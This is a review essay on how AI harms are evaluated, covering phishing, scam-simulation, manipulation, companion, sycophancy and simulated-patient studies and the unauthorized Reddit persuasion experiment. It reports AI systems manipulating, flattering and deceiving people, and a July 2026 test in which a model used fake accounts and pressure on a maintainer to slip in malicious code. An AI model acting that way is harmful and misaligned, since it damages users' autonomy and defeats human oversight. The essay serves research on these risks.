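Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, recruited 180 American workers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The workers supplied details such as their employer, job title and duties, a coworker's first name, and a project they shared. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote phishing emails to each worker at four levels of detail, ranging from the employer alone to everything the worker had supplied. The workers knew that all the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

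Across 1,436 ratings, the share in which workers said they would open the link rose from 31.9 percent at the lowest level to 43.0 percent at the highest. The workers knew the emails were phishing, so they presumably imagined receiving them at work without knowing, which made the survey a kind of role play in which they played themselves. Francia and colleagues accordingly say they cannot estimate real click rates.

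The comparison between levels is more reliable because the same people judged all four in the same survey. But it only shows what happens when an attacker's information comes from the target. A criminal who has to work out someone's job from the internet will make more mistakes, and mistakes can backfire. When the workers explained their ratings, a third of their comments about personal details were negative, usually because a detail did not fit. One worker objected to an email about lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans".

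The explanations also show a weakness that a click count would not show. Of 62 comments about the choice of email, 58 were negative, and some workers said that a real colleague would have used a chat app or phoned. An AI model may write a plausible request without knowing how people in a particular office normally make one.

Francia and colleagues chose a survey because a field experiment would have meant sending deceptive emails about real coworkers and projects to real workplaces, and they did not want to put participants, coworkers or employers at risk. Consent is a problem for the coworkers as well as the recipient, since the coworkers had not agreed to anything. Some researchers consider field tests acceptable, however. Francia and colleagues describe an experiment in which Czybik and colleagues used information from web searches to write AI phishing emails, sent them to about 7,700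 people and counted the clicks.

In the other study, participants judged emails written for other people. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, used public Instagram posts by 200 people to generate phishing emails, which they never sent. They say testing such emails on their targets raises substantial ethical concerns, so they paid 70 other people to rate screenshots. One group saw the AI-written phishing, and the other saw real phishing that people had reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Both groups also saw ordinary emails from the energy company Enron.

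The raters found the AI-written phishing slightly less suspicious than the Enron emails, with average suspicion scores of 2.75 and 3.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the real phishing 4.44. The researchers had not told the raters that the study was about AI-generated phishing, so they had less reason to be on guard than the workers in the other survey.

The large gap partly reflects which emails the raters saw. The real phishing emails came from reports, so somebody had already recognised each one as suspicious, and successful phishing that nobody noticed was left out. The researchers also removed links and personal identifiers from the screenshots for safety and privacy, which could make a phishing email look safer than it would in an inbox. When Heiding and colleagues asked recruits in 2024 what had made their emails suspicious, the most common answer was the sender.

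The raters also couldn't check the personal details. A typical AI-written email used only one or two facts from the target's posts and included many more names and places that the model had made up. A stranger can't tell that a friend is invented, but the target would know. However, a mention of a recent trip has its full effect only on the person who took it, so it is hard to say whether the real targets would be more or less suspicious than the raters. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues say that their ratings measure how plausible and suspicious the emails seem to a neutral reader, not how well the attacks would work.

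### A simulated scammer with an exit word

*ImmuniFraug* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training tool that lets people talk, by text or voice, to a language model playing a scammer. The tool covers ten kinds of scam common in China. The researchers say it replicates the psychological pressure of real scams. They randomly assigned 846 Chinese undergraduates either to use the tool or to read official material about the same kind of scam.

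Before using the tool, students read a disclaimer that the exercise was educational. The researchers told them not to reveal real personal information or make any payments, and gave them a word that would end the simulation immediately. The conversation lasted at most five rounds and ended earlier if the student identified the scam or refused to continue. The model then stopped playing the fraudster and gave feedback.

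These rules remove much of what makes a real scam hard to escape. A student can end the exercise by saying "this is a scam", but a real caller can argue, make threats or ring again the next day. Recognising a fraud also does little to help someone whose money has already gone. The exit word resembles the button in the noise experiments, which helped some people even though nobody pressed it. Because the students knew from the start that the caller was a fraudster, the tool couldn't test whether they would have realised this for themselves.

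The simulation seems to reproduce some tactics well. One student who said she had been scammed before found it very similar to what had happened to her, and another said the voice left little time to think. The students scored an average of 56.95 on an immersion scale that runs from 7 to 77. However, that scale measures how absorbed people are in a story, and someone can be absorbed in a thriller without believing they are in danger.

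The researchers interviewed 15 students and recorded two of them as having been scammed in the simulation. One of the two said she had been curious how the scammer would respond to different answers. "In real life, I'd just hang up the phone", she said. She may have been exploring the tool without being deceived by it, and an evaluator who counted such students as victims would overstate the success rate. Another student pointed out that a romance scam builds up much more gradually, and that nobody could simulate a three-day conversation in such a study.

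Yuan and colleagues found that students who had used the tool did slightly better on a test of fraud awareness than those who had read the official material (p = 0.026). The researchers report a small effect of 0.15 standard deviations, but the published averages, 35.06 and 34.73, differ by even less, so at least one of the figures appears to be wrong. The students took the test straight after the training, and the researchers did not check whether they later resisted a real scam.

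The time limit and the exit word are reasonable protections for students, and people may learn from a simulation that doesn't frighten them. But the study didn't measure how students would cope with a scammer who won't let them go.

### From a click to a loss

None of these researchers let a scam reach the point where someone lost money. Heiding and colleagues did try to calculate what would come next in their 2024 study, because they wanted to know whether AI makes phishing more profitable. They estimated a criminal's expected revenue per email as:

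expected revenue = payoff × chance of a click × *q*

*q* is the chance that a click leads to money for the criminal. This formula is close to the one for expected harm, but it counts the criminal's gains instead of the victim's losses. The table applies the four factors of expected harm to the emails that the AI wrote and sent on its own.

| Factor | What the study provides | What remains unknown |
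|---|---|---|
| Target is reached | Included in the 54% click rate | How many recruits saw the email, and how many strangers a criminal would reach |
| Target acts | Included in the 54% click rate | How often people click if they have not signed up for marketing emails |
| Action leads to a loss | An assumed *q* of 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9% | How often a click leads to theft |
| Severity | An industry estimate that criminals gain $136 per success | What victims lose, and any other harm to them |

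The researchers found no credible estimate of *q*, so they used conversion rates from marketing, which measure the share of website visitors who buy something. The median is 2.35 percent, and industry rates range from 0.6 percent in real estate to 7.9 percent for food and drink. With the median, the expected revenue is 0.54 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.72 per email. The lowest rate gives $0.44 and the highest $5.79.

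Uncertainty about *q* therefore matters much more than chance variation in the clicks. The upper end of the interval for the click rate is about twice the lower end, but the highest value of *q* is 13 times the lowest. The true value of *q* could also lie outside that range, because illegitimate businesses may have different conversion rates, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, tricking someone into typing a password may be easier than selling them a house. If a quarter of clicks led to a theft, the expected revenue would be about $18 per email. Recruiting more volunteers would narrow the interval for clicks but would not reduce the uncertainty about *q*.

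The conclusion that fully automated email scams are more profitable than ones written by human experts holds despite most of these problems, because the AI's advantage comes mainly from saving time, which has little to do with whether the targets volunteered. Writing an email took the experts about 30 minutes including research, while the researchers allowed one minute for the automated system. Using the median conversion rate and Russian wages to represent a criminal's alternative earnings, they estimated that the experts would lose $2 an hour and the AI would make about $95. If people who click on AI-written emails were only half as likely to lose money as those who click on the experts' emails, the AI would still make about $43 an hour.

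The number of people a criminal would need to target to break even is much less certain. Heiding and colleagues estimated that building the AI system would cost about $16,000 in labour. To recover that cost, a criminal would have to target 2,859 people at the highest conversion rate, 10,213 at the median and 54,123 at the lowest. The experiment can't establish which of these figures is closest to the truth.

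The $136 payoff is no better as a measure of severity. The average loss per phishing complaint to the FBI is about $1,100, eight times as much, although people who lose a lot may be more likely to complain. Using that figure would raise the result from $1.72 to about $14 per email, even if the volunteers behaved the same way. Neither figure includes the months that someone like Luisa Westphal can spend locked out of her accounts.

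## AI persuasion and emotional harm tested on paid participants

Researchers who study scams have to stop before anyone loses money, but those who study persuasion can let an AI system change a volunteer's mind and then measure the change. A volunteer who consented can still leave with a different opinion about a tax, an investment or a quarrel with a friend. It is harder to tell whether the new opinion harms them, how long it lasts, and whether they would have changed their mind with more at stake.

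### Manipulation with a few dollars at stake

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies in which Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health.

The researchers define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. Rational persuasion offers evidence that the person can examine. In their view, manipulation is always harmful as a process because it undermines people's ability to decide for themselves. It also has a harmful outcome if it succeeds and the new belief or choice is bad for the person. This is close to Feinberg's distinction between a wrong and a setback. The researchers therefore measured separately how often the model used manipulative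 cues (propensity) and how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour (efficacy).

Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read six cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. For half of these people, the model had instructions to use manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other half, it had instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Everyone then gave their opinion again and chose whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

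In the policy studies, the model used a manipulative cue in 30.3 percent of its replies when its instructions called for such cues, and in 8.8 percent when the instructions did not. The table gives some of the outcomes, calculated from the published counts. The rows on switching include only people who at first disagreed with the side the cards or the model favoured.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a goal | AI told to manipulate |
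|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: gave up some bonus to donate | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked a bonus on their strategy | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up some bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the policy studies, the model used manipulative cues more than three times as often when instructed to manipulate, but no outcome changed significantly. Across all three subject areas, only three of the 12 comparisons between the two AI groups were significant. An evaluator therefore can't count a model's manipulative cues and infer how many people it will sway. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, though this doesn't prove that they backfire, since the model may have used them more on people who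 were already resisting.

The cue counts are also uncertain. The language model that did the counting was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples but only 57 percent on a set full of borderline ones. When a language model played the participant, the share of replies with cues roughly doubled, to 64.5 percent and 22.3 percent. The researchers think this is because simulated participants talk differently from real ones. So even a measure of the model's own behaviour depends on who is replying to it.

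The comparison with the cards is also weak because no participant talked to an AI without a hidden goal. The gap between 31 and 46 percent may therefore partly reflect good arguments or the appeal of a conversation, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive" efficacy. The measure also doesn't establish that anyone made a bad choice, since someone who moves from a risky fund to a stable one may be better off.

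Participants had little to lose. In the American policy studies, they could give up some or all of a $3 bonus. In the finance studies, they divided a hypothetical $1,000 between two funds and could then stake another $1, of which they could lose half. In the health studies, they could trade some or all of their bonus for a few days' supply of a supplement. Even these losses were partly a pretence, because the researchers had invented the non-profits, funds and supplements.

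The AI had less effect on what people did with this money than on their opinions. In the policy studies, it raised switching by 14 to 18 percentage points over the cards, but raised donations by less than three points, which was not significant. The two figures describe different people, since many donors already agreed with the cause. Still, they are a reason not to assume that someone who changes their mind about an invented fund would also move their pension. Larger stakes might make people more careful, as they seemed to in the experiment with real bank accounts, or more anxious and easier to influence.

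The researchers took all of these measurements in the same session as the conversation and report no follow-up. A later check would have been hard to interpret, because participants had to watch a debriefing video and take a quiz before leaving. In the policy studies, the researchers also forbade participants to leave the browser window, so that they couldn't discover that the non-profits did not exist. In ordinary life, a person deciding whether to donate can look up the charity or ask a friend, so this rule may have made the AI look more effective than it would be elsewhere.

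Results also varied by country, and 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries were significant. In health and policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit money even though their beliefs strengthened less often, so which population looks more susceptible depends on whether the evaluator measures beliefs or spending.

### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

Other experiments differ in how much of the participant's own life they involve, and in those that involve the least, participants imagine the whole situation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) asked 1,137 people to imagine using an app from a fictional company, Companiona. Each person read a short exchange in which a user said goodbye and the companion replied, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 74 out of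 100 when the companion grabbed the user's arm and refused to let them go, compared with 46 for a neutral reply. When the companion said it had one more thing to tell the user, the average was 43, which was not significantly different from the neutral reply.

These participants judged a message from a character they had never spoken to. A user who has talked to a companion every night for a year might find the same message touching or feel guilty about leaving, and the experiment can't measure either reaction.

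In another of the experiments, 1,161 people each received $3 for a live 15-minute conversation with a chatbot called Jessie. The software then told them to say goodbye and offered three wordings. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from real apps. On average, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages after the neutral reply, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages after Jessie said there was one more thing to say.

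De Freitas and colleagues describe the effect as an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but it amounts to less than a minute and a half. The participants also had not decided to leave. They said goodbye because the software instructed them to, and they may have had nothing else to do. The extra messages did not always mean that the manipulation had worked, since many people were simply being polite. In about three-quarters of the conversations that the researchers coded by hand, all of which continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they were leaving.

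The researchers had expected that guilt would not explain why people stayed after such a brief acquaintance, and it didn't. In another experiment, they compared conversations of five and 15 minutes and found that the promise of one more thing worked equally well after both. That supports their conclusion that a hook based on curiosity doesn't need a long relationship. The comparison provides little evidence about guilt, and they accept that much longer or more intimate conversations could make other tactics more effective.

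The paper's abstract mentions an analysis of "1,200 real farewells". The apps' replies were real, but GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversations before the researchers sent a prepared goodbye. Across five apps, 37.4 percent of the replies were manipulative. A sixth app, designed for well-being, produced no manipulative replies, so the rate for all 1,200 was about 31 percent. In a preliminary study, the researchers examined conversations typed by real users and found, for example, a goodbye in 23 percent of 2,650 conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot, but they did not count manipulative replies. The paper therefore establishes that popular apps send such replies and that paid volunteers respond to them, but the researchers did not observe an app persuading a regular user to stay.

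Some volunteers reacted more strongly than the time they spent or the number of messages would suggest. After a fixed-length conversation with Jessie, a chatbot with an invented persona, one volunteer posted a screenshot on Reddit. Another replied that the chatbot had brought back memories of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

### A quarrel of one's own

Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too readily, have used both imagined and real conflicts. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute they had read about and read one AI reply. Another 800 recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Both experiments randomly assigned people to an AI that took their side or one that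 did not. The table compares the average ratings of people whose AI took their side with those of the others.

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the AI's replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

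Opinions of the AI changed by the same amount in both experiments, but the effects on how people judged the conflict were much smaller when the conflict was their own. One explanation is that people know a lot about their own quarrels and care how they end, so a chatbot's opinion influences them less. If so, an evaluator who relied on imagined disputes would overstate the effect on relationships but measure the AI's appeal fairly well.

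But the two experiments differed in other ways. The imagined disputes came from an online forum whose users had judged the person to be in the wrong, while the researchers chose more ambiguous types of conflict for people to recall. One group read a single message and the other had a conversation. The drop from 62 to 25 percent therefore can't be attributed to personal involvement alone.

The live experiment also lacked a neutral adviser for comparison. One chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other had instructions to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The supportive chatbot may have made people more certain that they were right, the critical one may have made them less certain, or both. The experiment therefore can't show how much harm flattery does compared with balanced advice or no advice.

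The conflicts were real, but Cheng and colleagues chose fairly low-stakes types of dispute to limit distress, and screened out people who couldn't recall a similar one. They measured whether people thought they should apologise or change, not whether they later did. Afterwards, they told everyone that the researchers had assigned the chatbot's opinion. Someone who gets the same flattery from an ordinary app doesn't get that correction, and may act on the advice the same day.

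*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on whether a warning would help. The researchers recruited 2,800 people and analysed the answers of 2,610. Everyone discussed a real dispute with a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't show the effect of the sycophancy itself. The four groups differed only in the banner above the chat. The first saw no banner, and the second read that the chatbot was an AI. The third and fourth also read that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the fourth read in addition that this could damage relationships and well-being.

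Both warnings about sycophancy slightly reduced trust in the chatbot. Neither had a statistically significant effect on people's belief that they were right or on their willingness to repair the relationship. The paper's title is somewhat stronger than this evidence supports. Ibrahim and colleagues had set 0.15 standard deviations in advance as the smallest effect of interest, but their results are compatible with the warnings reducing people's belief that they were right by up to 0.19 or 0.20, depending on the warning. The evidence against a useful effect is better for willingness to repair, at least with the more severe warning, whose 95 percent interval ends at 0.09.

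The result also bears on informed consent, since these warnings resemble what a candid consent form would contain. In phishing research, people who knew what the study was about became better at spotting fake emails. If knowing about sycophancy does little to protect people from it, researchers could tell volunteers more without spoiling the experiment. But the banner's only warning was that the chatbot "may" agree too readily. Telling participants in a consent form that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to take their side might have a larger effect.

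### Weeks of use

Loneliness and emotional dependence build up over time, so OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied them in a longer randomised trial, described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). The researchers compared a text chatbot with two voice versions, one neutral and one more engaging. They also compared personal conversations with impersonal and open-ended ones. Participants gave informed consent and received $100 for completing the study.

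The outcomes are closer to harm than extra seconds spent in a chat. One questionnaire measured loneliness, another measured how distressed people felt when separated from the chatbot and how much they thought they needed it, and a third measured compulsive use with bad consequences for health or social life. The researchers also asked about time spent socialising, because a person may feel less lonely while seeing less of their friends.

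Random assignment makes the trial well suited to testing whether one type of chatbot or conversation is worse than another. Its registered questions compare only chatbot users with one another, so they can't establish whether using a chatbot at all makes people lonelier. If participants choose how much to talk, random assignment also can't show whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people talk more.

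Payment also makes dependence harder to interpret. In usage records, someone who returns to a chatbot because a study pays them to may look the same as someone who depends on it. Asking about distress helps to distinguish the two, but participants know the chatbot is part of a study that will end, so they may rely on it less than they otherwise would.

The rules of a study can also change how people use a chatbot. One set of conversations in the preliminary study by De Freitas and colleagues came from an earlier experiment in which 314 people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. In the other sets, people said goodbye more often as conversations grew longer. In the week-long experiment this rise levelled off, which the researchers attribute to the fixed length of the sessions. Someone whose session has a set end doesn't have to decide when to stop, but an evaluator of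 dependence would want to measure, among other things, how hard people find it to stop.

### Persuasion without permission

Researchers at the University of Zurich neither paid the people in their experiment nor asked for their consent. The experiment ran between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). The forum had 3.8 million members, according to Ho's *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). The team used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments without telling the forum's users or moderators.

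Forum users award a "delta" to a comment that has changed their view. According to The Decoder, the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reported the team's claim that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human comments.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports the researchers' defence. They said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said the subject was important enough to justify it.

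The moderators objected that the researchers had not asked them and had manipulated people instead of just observing them. The AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The forum depends on people trusting that they are talking to humans, and Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether they still would. Losing that trust would also harm people who never read any of the AI comments.

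The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and said the risks were minimal and the findings too important to suppress. After the criticism spread, the university promised a detailed investigation and said the researchers had decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported.

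The design solved some of the problems with paid volunteers. The users had posted their own opinions, were not paid to read the replies, and had no reason to suspect an experiment. They also had not consented to any of it, so the deception was real in the sense that matters to the constitutive argument.

But this did not make the evidence much better. A delta is a proxy for persuasion, and users award it in public on a forum where changing one's mind earns approval. It may mean that someone has abandoned a belief or only that they thought a comment made a good point, and it doesn't show whether any change of view lasted. People who post there have also invited counterarguments, so they may be easier to persuade than people who haven't.

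The claim that AI was more persuasive than humans is weaker still. The researchers posted every AI comment to persuade, while some ordinary users may only have wanted to ask a question or make a joke. The AI could also claim any experience that suited its argument, which an honest person could not do. A comment about sexual violence may carry more weight if its author claims to have survived it. The comparison therefore does not separate the quality of the AI's arguments from the advantage of lying about who was making them.

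The experiment is good evidence that AI comments can win acknowledgement from people who don't know they are being tested. The studies by Akbulut and colleagues are more useful for estimating how much a conversation with an AI changes people's opinions, even though the charities were invented, because they randomly assigned people to the AI or the cards and measured opinions before and after. The Zurich team's claims are also harder to check because public access to the draft ended within days of the announcement.

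### People who are hard to recruit

Some of the people whose decisions matter most are unlikely to join a paid online study. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) consider how an AI might persuade people who are supposed to keep AI under control. In one scenario, an engineer at an AI company accepts a code change that contains a security flaw. In another, a chief executive relaxes safety standards.

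Levy and colleagues explain why experiments on such decisions would be hard to make ecologically valid. The most important people to study are experts in high demand, who are expensive and difficult to recruit. Outsiders often can't see how these companies work, and conditions inside them keep changing. High stakes are also difficult to recreate artificially. An effective attack might proceed in small steps over months, so studying one would require a long, costly and ethically difficult experiment.

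An incident in July 2026 suggests what such an attack might look like. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It set up fake accounts to propose and endorse the change, and emailed the project's maintainer, pressing them to accept it. People noticed and stopped the attempt. The targets had not volunteered, so the incident avoids the problems of consent. But the testers had deliberately given the model unusual freedom, and Levy and colleagues say the incident therefore reveals little about how often such attacks would happen in normal use.

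One suggestion is that ordinary software engineers could stand in for specialists at AI companies if specialisation makes little difference to how easily people are persuaded. Researchers would first have to recruit at least some specialists to find out whether it does.

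## Simulated patients and users in place of people at risk

Ordinary software engineers may be able to stand in for the specialists that persuasion researchers struggle to recruit. Finding a stand-in for someone with psychosis is much harder, and few ethics boards would let an evaluator send such a person to a chatbot to see whether it makes their delusions worse. Many evaluators therefore have a language model play the victim. No one consents to the harm or suffers it, so in Feinberg's terms there is neither a wrong nor a setback to measure. The evaluator has to judge from a transcript alone what would have happened to a person.

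### How to build a synthetic victim

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (Matthew Nour and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) gives unusually full instructions for using simulated patients and users in place of people at risk. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Microsoft AI, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

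The 30 simulated users covered every combination of five vulnerabilities and six things that a user might want from a chatbot. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), mania and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The things a user might want included agreement with a distorted belief, approval for a risky action, and reassurance that nothing is wrong.

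Each simulated user has a short paragraph of instructions. For psychosis combined with risky action, the simulating model plays someone who is thinking of confronting the people they believe are watching them, or of cutting off friends, and who presents this as sensible self-protection. A general instruction requires the model to invent a realistic background, write as the user would, and steer the conversation towards the goal without revealing it. The model must never ask for explicit methods of self-harm, violence or crime, so the test leaves out some of the most dangerous requests a real user could make.

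The simulated user then talks to the chatbot under test for up to ten turns, each a message and a reply. Another model, the judge, scores the chatbot from 1 to 10 on 13 scales, which cover, for example, whether it reinforced a delusion, encouraged dependence or failed to respond to signs of suicide risk.

The chatbot's replies are the only part of the transcript that isn't simulated, but they too may differ from its usual replies if it detects that it is being tested.

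Other evaluators plan the conversation in more detail. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, test ten models for 809 kinds of helpful or harmful behaviour. For each behaviour, a language model writes scenarios containing a persona, a reason for seeking help, a hidden aim of making the chatbot fail, and instructions for what the simulated user does at particular turns. In one example, a learner asks the chatbot to choose between a design course and a programming course, and at the third turn mentions that the enrolment deadline is close. The researchers adapt every scenario for a teenager and an adult, but no teenagers take part.

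The planned moves make the test more repeatable. When the researchers ran the same scenarios several times, pairs of conversations differed in whether they covered the scenario's objectives 6.1 percent of the time with the planned moves and 18.9 percent without them. This consistency helps an evaluator compare models, since each faces roughly the same pressure. But real users don't follow a plan, and a chatbot's worst failure might occur in a conversation that no planner would have written.

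### What the simulated patients revealed

Nour and colleagues held 810 conversations with nine chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which now have successors. At least 518 of the conversations, or 64 percent, included a reply that the judge scored 7 or higher for concerning behaviour. They found concerning replies with every type of vulnerable user and from most of the chatbots. The problems tended to build up over several turns, and some newer models did better than older ones.

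Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the nine chatbots tested, accounted for only two of those 518 conversations, but it was also the judge. One of the journal's reviewers noticed that Claude seemed to rate its own replies as less concerning than GPT-5.2 rated them, which could distort a ranking. But the bias would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

The 64 percent failure rate comes from simulated users who all had a vulnerability and kept pushing for a bad answer, so it doesn't estimate how often chatbots fail real users. If one real conversation in 200 were like that (an invented figure), and the chatbots failed in 64 percent of those, they would fail this way in about 0.3 percent of all conversations. A simulation can't measure how common such conversations really are.

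Another reviewer was concerned that the simulated users, each built around a condition's core features, might not capture how much real patients vary. Gender, ethnicity, education and other factors affect how a condition appears in written messages. For instance, one person who feels watched might describe a conspiracy, while another might ask an apparently technical question about a router. Nour and colleagues agreed, and added that biases in the simulating model's training data could affect the users it portrays. They now describe their results as a "risk floor" because a finite set of simulations will miss some dangerous combinations.

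That description is reasonable if it means that these chatbots have at least the weaknesses the study found. The study's failure rate is not necessarily a minimum, because real users may press less persistently than the simulated ones.

The reviewer also questioned whether all of the behaviours on the judge's scales are harmful. Therapists who treat psychosis often try to make unusual experiences seem more normal. Some patients fear a relapse so much that they watch constantly for symptoms, and this anxiety can make a relapse more likely. A reply that plays down a symptom could therefore help one person and endanger another. The researchers accepted that reassurance and validation can be therapeutic, and that their meaning depends on context. A judge that reads ten turns about an invented patient has very little context, because the patient has no history beyond what the simulating model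 makes up.

A third objection concerned the study's central claim that chatbots and vulnerable users draw each other into a worsening loop. The original data showed only that conversations got worse. The researchers therefore replaced the first reply that scored 7 or higher in each conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower than in the unaltered version. In a separate test, making the user's message calmer also made the chatbot's next reply safer.

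These experiments are good evidence of how the user affects the chatbot, but not of how the chatbot affects the user, which is where any harm would occur. The simulated user had instructions to keep pushing even after the safer reply, which the researchers say makes its behaviour hard to interpret. A real person might calm down, lose their temper or close the app. The conversations also lasted only ten turns, while some of the users in recent tragedies had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot.

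### Why experts' ratings of realism are not enough

Evaluators often defend simulated users by asking experts whether the simulations seem real. Nour and colleagues recruited 27 doctors, who gave the simulated messages an average realism score of 4.14 out of 5. The doctors knew that an AI had written the messages and saw only one exchange at a time. Sixteen did not disclose a specialty, and six of the other 11 were family doctors, so it is unclear how many regularly treat psychosis.

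The doctors also rated how safe the chatbots' replies were. Their scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's, compared with 0.41 between two doctors who rated the same reply. The researchers conclude that the judge's scores correlate with doctors' scores at least as well as doctors' scores correlate with one another. The figures support this, but they also show that doctors agree only moderately about which replies are dangerous. The researchers adjusted for how harshly each doctor scored overall, so the correlations measure agreement about which replies are worse than others, not about the exact score a reply deserves. Nobody could check either set of scores against what happened to a patient.

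For ImpactBench, ten experts from within the project rated the realism of 86 simulated conversations at 3.07 out of 4 on average and considered 81 percent of them somewhat or very realistic. They also judged that the simulated user put significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot in 71 percent of the conversations. Overall, the models avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1 percent of the conversations designed to provoke it. Readers need to know about the pressure to interpret that figure, because a believable user can still be unusual.

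An expert who reads one simulated conversation can judge whether a real person might have written the messages, but not whether simulated users as a group behave like real ones. Suppose 30 percent of real patients hide their worst symptom from a chatbot, while simulated patients always mention it. Each simulated conversation could look genuine, because most real patients do mention it. But the evaluator would never see how the chatbot responds to patients who don't.

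Harm also depends on more than the words in a conversation. An actor can imitate a heart attack well enough to worry a doctor, but testing a heart drug on the actor would not show how the drug affects people with heart disease.

Superficial realism may not matter much to the results either, according to an experiment by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues. They altered the simulated users' capital letters, punctuation and occasional characters to make the messages look more like casual typing. This changed the share of failures they detected by only 1.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a 4.2-point decrease to a 1.4-point increase, though typing errors may still make a simulated user more convincing to an expert.

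### Simulated and real users on the same tasks

A better check is to give simulated users and real people the same tasks and compare the results. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lost in Simulation*, using customer-service tasks, such as returning an order, handled by an AI agent that ran on GPT-4o. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67 to 76 percent.

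The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Among Americans, the agent's success rate differed from its rate with simulated customers by an average of 15.1 percentage points across six levels of difficulty. The agent succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with real customers on tasks where it had always failed with simulated ones, and 39.0 percent of the time on tasks where its success rate with simulated customers had been 60 percent.

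Some of this gap would appear even if the simulated customers behaved exactly like real ones. The researchers sorted tasks by difficulty after only five simulated runs of each, and a task with a true success rate of 20 percent will fail all five about a third of the time. Tasks that failed every run would therefore tend to do better in any repeat. But this effect can't easily explain why the average error was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points), because the researchers compared both groups with the same simulated results.

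Conversations with simulated and real customers also went wrong for different reasons. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62 percent of the failures with real people, but only 40 percent of those with simulated customers. The simulated customers seemed to follow instructions more precisely, and they were also more polite. An evaluator who relied on them would learn too little about how the agent handles a customer who is confused or leaves something out.

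Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, also found that a simulated user was more competent than real people at using chatbots to answer questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The simulated user failed to reproduce human mistakes and greatly overestimated how often people would reach the right answer. Real people often changed the question or made it ambiguous, for example by leaving out a number the chatbot needed. In more than 300 conversations, people got the answer wrong although GPT-4o always got it right when given the full question. GPT-4o had told them the right answer in only 36 percent of those conversations.

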